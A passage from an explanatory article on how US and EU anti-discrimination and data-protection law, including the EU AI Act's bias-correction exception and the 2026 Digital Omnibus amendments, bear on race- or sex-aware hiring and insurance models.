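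These rules expose a national employer to legal risk with either kind of model. Federal agencies are more likely to object to a model that takes account of race than to a blind one with unequal results, but a private plaintiff or the state of Illinois could object to the blind one. The rules probably make full blinding more attractive to cautious lawyers, even where averaging would produce a more accurate and less unequal ranking.

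### What European law allows

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Direct discrimination by race or sex is much harder to justify, and better predictions are not enough to justify it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exemption letting insurers charge men and women different prices would be invalid from December 2012.

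Insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex if it is a genuine risk factor in its own right, according to European Commission guidelines that Lindholm and colleagues cite. Averaging fits this rule well because it is meant to keep only the part of a factor's weight that is unrelated to sex. But the Court has treated the use of some criteria as direct discrimination when they are inseparable from a protected attribute, as pregnancy is from sex. This reasoning might apply to a model that marked down graduates of a women's college, even if the model was blind to gender.

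Strict quotas are difficult in Europe too. The Court has let public employers prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, as long as the employer considers each candidate individually. It has rejected automatic preferences, so a formula that adds the same points for every member of a group would be hard to reconcile with those rulings.

European organisations face another obstacle, because data-protection law generally forbids them from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In its original form, the exception covered only developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, and only where the data were strictly necessary. Developers must first consider whether other data, such as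 synthetic records, would do. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, extended the exception beyond high-risk systems. It also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027. For now, then, an employer may be allowed to look for bias in a hiring model without having a duty under the Act to do so.

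The exception covers correcting bias as well as measuring it, which suggests that a developer could train a model with ethnicity and then average it out. But it doesn't give the developer a right to use ethnicity when deciding about an individual. The duty to delete the data could also make it harder to maintain a model that keeps learning, like the ones in the hiring study, because the developer would need new ethnicity data for each retraining.
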